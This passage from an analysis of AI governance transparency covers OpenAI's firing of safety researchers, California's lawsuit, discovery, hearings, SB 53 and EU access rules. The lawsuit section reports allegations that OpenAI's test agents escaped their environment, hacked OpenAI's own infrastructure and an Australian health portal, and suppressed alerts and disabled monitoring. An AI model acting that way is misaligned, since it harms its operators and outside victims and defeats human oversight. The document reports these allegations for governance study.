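OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said in a statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

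Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that someone told him in his exit call that he had talked too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

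OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not identify the information or say how the three had mishandled it.

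The two accounts are partly compatible, since Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have shared something OpenAI had not cleared. To decide between them, a researcher would need the messages, evidence of how staff understood the rule at the time, and some record of how the company treated other people who broke it. None of that is public. Both sides also have a reason to promote their own version, since Korbak and Balesni are defending their reputations and OpenAI was about to invite in more evaluators.

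The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to outsiders, whichever account is right. An employee deciding whether to answer an academic's email knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over information and that the company has not publicly explained what they did. thezvi makes the same point about the assessors who have since begun work at OpenAI and will need its staff to speak frankly. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though this is secondhand and comes from one of the parties.

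Wang wrote that the three were not the first to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers for feedback. In both episodes, the public learned what the dismissed people chose to tell and almost nothing from the company's records. Two episodes don't establish a pattern, however, and companies in every industry dismiss people for leaks.

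### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can order a company to open such files. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains some of the most direct claims yet made about OpenAI's governance practice. The state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it believes they are true but has yet to prove them.

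Several of the allegations concern what happened inside the company:

- OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
- In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.
- Its experimental agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
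- Its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

The first allegation is a charge of decoupling. If the state can prove it, researchers would have an example of decoupling established by evidence from the company's own files. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

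According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission against a company's own interest is better evidence than an accusation, but IBTimes UK adds that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Readers can't yet tell how serious most of the incidents were. The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, which is compatible with the state's account of the portal break-in.

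Pusateri also objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In an email quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. Bonta's lawyers used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its announcement in early October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Company lawyers who see disclosures used this way may well advise clients to disclose less.

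### From subpoena to public record

The dispute over what OpenAI has disclosed shows how slowly even a state can obtain records. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to the company telling it to preserve everything related to the attack. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) summarised the letter on 4 August. At the end of September, Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. The state claimed that by mid-November it had received only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that OpenAI had sent to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

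If the state's description is accurate, California's attorney general had seen less of OpenAI's internal material four months after the attack than METR's team had read by invitation in six days. METR had narrower questions, and OpenAI had reason to expect METR to treat it fairly. A company facing penalties has a strong incentive to give its opponent only what the law requires.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, is more powerful. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that it could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state has asked for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. A court could instead count each misled customer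 and reach a far larger sum. For people who study governance, the documents could easily matter more than the penalties.

Documents handed over in discovery don't automatically become public. Judges commonly let the parties mark documents as confidential, so outsiders see mainly what the lawyers file in open court or show at trial. If the case settles first, as Myrow warns it might, most of the documents could stay in the lawyers' files.

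A settlement can instead make company records public. In 1998 American states and the tobacco companies settled their lawsuits on terms that required the companies to release their internal documents. Scholars have since written hundreds of papers from the archive, which now holds millions of documents. The lawsuits could have ended without it, but the states asked for it. Bonta could make a similar request, for example that OpenAI release its incident records and approval decisions after several years, with technical details removed.

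Other cases may produce different records. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its business practices, including company policies and the sycophancy of its models, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). The documents might show why the company had no deployment test for sycophancy in spring 2025.

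### The Musk case

*Musk v. OpenAI* has already produced governance records that researchers can use, though they concern the company's leaders more than its decisions about models. Elon Musk's *Verified First Amended Complaint* against Altman, OpenAI and others includes claims for breach of contract. A plaintiff swears to the facts in a verified complaint, but it still gives only the plaintiff's account.

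Testimony from the case is more valuable because opposing lawyers have a motive to ask how a witness knows something, and the transcript lets academics see the answer. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had written for the company's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Under questioning, he said that most of the supporting screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Someone with only a leaked copy of the memo could easily have mistaken it for a firsthand account.

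The transcript became public in November 2025, months before the trial, which The Sacramento Bee reported was due in late April 2026. Pretrial filings can therefore reach scholars before a verdict. But lawyers asked about the matters in dispute, chiefly OpenAI's founding promises, its change of structure and its leaders' honesty. A historian of the board can learn a lot from the transcript, but it contains much less about how the safety team's results reached the people who approved a release, because no claim in the case depended on that.

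Companies can also use discovery against their critics. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two small groups that had criticised its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded their communications with former OpenAI employees, among others. Nathan Calvin of Encode called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were backing its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

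Those subpoenas sought material like the notes an academic keeps from interviewing OpenAI staff under a promise of anonymity. Courts don't always protect such promises. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, demanded confidential interviews that Boston College had recorded with former Irish paramilitaries, and judges made the college hand over some of them. Field and colleagues promised to delete their transcripts, but deletion removes the danger only if it happens before a subpoena arrives.

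### Legislative inquiries

Legislators can obtain documents too, and they often publish them faster than a court would. In November 2018 a committee of the British House of Commons compelled the founder of Six4Three, an app developer that was suing Facebook, to hand over internal Facebook emails he had obtained through the lawsuit. A Californian court had sealed the papers, but the committee published about 250 pages of them within two weeks.

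Facebook objected, with some justification, that Six4Three had picked the emails to tell one side of the story. Six4Three's lawyers had chosen them to win a case, and the committee's members, who had their own interest in making news, then selected from those. Hearings also test evidence less strictly than trials do. Each member has a few minutes to question a witness, nobody has to prove anything, and a chief executive who promises to write to the committee later usually avoids answering the question. Hearings are most useful for putting a company's position on the record, in words that researchers can compare with documents that emerge afterwards.

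### Who receives information under the new laws

Unlike lawsuits, reporting duties apply before anything has gone wrong. For scholars, the most important feature of a reporting law is who receives the information.

| | Status | The public | The regulator | Outside evaluators | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety policies and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | No audit duty | Only what the public gets |
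| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety policies | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | No audit duty | Only what the public gets |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; enforcement of the underlying duties since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to address risk | Safety policies, full reports on each model, serious incidents | Tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Only what the public gets |
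| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Access procedure open since 29 October 2025 | Some data already visible on a platform | Data needed to check compliance | Annual audits, under another article | Internal platform data, for approved projects |

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety policies. The state can therefore punish decoupling, which a transparency index cannot do. If the company in the constructed case had promised in its policy to keep the filter at its launch setting, the product team's change could have exposed the company to legal action. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. After that, they may lawfully destroy it, so it may be unavailable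 to later researchers.

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but most of the reportable categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An attack on a software company in which nobody gets hurt might not have to be reported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Some legislators want licensed private bodies to check AI companies. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on this in September 2026. According to CNBC, one sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The first appears to be SB 813, a 2025 bill that proposed a similar system. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, wants governments to license groups that test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without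 public oversight, evaluators would depend on large AI companies for revenue and have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff". In July, two members of Congress introduced a federal bill with similar provisions, the FRONTIER Act.

Licensing auditors may make them more independent of the company without making their audits more useful to scholars. Financial auditors are also licensed, but historians can't read their working papers.

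### Why regulators' files stay closed

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which no outsider has had before. SB 53 also exempts those summaries, along with incident reports and employees' reports, from the state's public records law, so the state will refuse an academic's request for them, even for pages that contain nothing sensitive.

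The exemption has a sensible purpose. Companies will describe their weaknesses more frankly if rivals can't get the reports through records requests, and those details could also help hackers. But the exemption covers the whole report, so it protects the date of a committee meeting as well as the method of an attack.

From 2027 the office must publish an annual anonymised summary that combines the companies' incident reports. This will be difficult to write because there are so few large developers. If one company has reported three break-ins by its agents and newspapers have covered two of them, calling it "a developer" will not hide its identity. Officials may respond by publishing only totals, but a total would not show whether 12 incidents came from 12 careless companies or from one careful company that reports everything.

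European regulators also receive information that researchers may be unable to obtain. Companies that sign the code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office their reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable, which is very close to what a governance researcher wants. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anyone in the EU can request a document from the Commission, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation.

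Regulators could let researchers study their files without publishing them. Statistical agencies already do this with tax and health records. Approved academics analyse the records in secure rooms and take away only the results. Neither SB 53 nor the code of practice creates such a scheme.

### Whether Article 40 reaches AI

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to a legal right of access for academics. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. A researcher affiliated with a research organisation submits a project on systemic risks, such as effects on elections or children, to a national regulator. She must disclose her funding, be independent of commercial interests, and show that she can protect the data. If the regulator approves the project, it orders the company to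 provide access. The company can ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

This removes the company's veto over who studies it, the weakness that Wagner saw in Meta's election study. The law covers only some uses of AI. Chatbots and generated summaries inside a designated service, such as Grok on X or the AI answers in Google Search, are covered when they add to that service's risks. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, far above the threshold for designation, which led the Commission to assess whether to designate it. The law does not cover a model sold through an API, which is neither a platform nor a search engine, and a model that only a company's own staff use is even further outside its scope.

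For the services it covers, Article 40 might give researchers some evidence about governance, though it is better known as a source of social media data. The Commission's detailed rules list data on the testing of new features before release as an example of what researchers can request. An academic could therefore ask for what a search company measured before it launched an AI summary. She would have a much weaker claim to the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch, because the law provides for access to data and not for interviews or attendance at meetings.

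### Compelled access and its costs

The strongest reason to compel access is that voluntary arrangements work least well for the companies that most need study, those that have handled their risks badly. Such a company can decline to take part, or leave quietly, as METR's pilot allowed. A legal duty brings these companies into the sample and places the same burden on all competitors, so a careful company doesn't suffer for being open. It also protects researchers, who no longer have to worry that a critical paper will lose them the next project.

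Security is the most serious objection. A government office that holds every company's account of its weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers, and public bodies are not obviously better defended than AI companies. Hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system in 2016. This risk is a good reason to avoid collecting attack methods and model weights in one place, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell a researcher how many days a committee took to approve a release.

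Companies also argue that compelled disclosure destroys trade secrets. xAI made this argument in December 2025 when it sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The argument is plausible for a dataset a rival could imitate, but much less so for a record of who approved a release.

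Preparing records is a bigger burden for a start-up, which might have to take engineers off their work, than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can pay a few people to do it. SB 53 addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Public agencies also have to pay staff to read the reports, vet the researchers and handle legal disputes.

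Defensive record-keeping is harder to solve, because it could make compelled access produce worse evidence than voluntary access. If staff expect a court or a scholar to read their messages, they may settle disputes by telephone, invite a lawyer to every difficult meeting, or write minutes that record only the decision. The tobacco industry's seminars on "caution in writing" taught people to do roughly this. In the constructed case, the engineers might never write their memo.

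A law could reduce the problem by specifying what companies must record instead of demanding whatever records they happen to keep. It could require a dated entry for every release decision, with the test results the committee saw, the names of the people who approved, and any objection in the objector's own words. A missing entry would then be a violation, so leaving things unrecorded would no longer be the safe choice. An objector could still come under pressure to soften her wording.

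Aviation has a way to collect the candid accounts that such a form would miss. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and other staff have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports in a database that anyone can search. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. An engineer at an AI company could use a similar system to report that a product team had loosened a filter without asking anyone. Because there are only a handful of frontier companies, her report would be easier to trace than a pilot's and would need heavier editing. The system would work best if it pooled reports from many AI developers and held each one until well after the launch it described.
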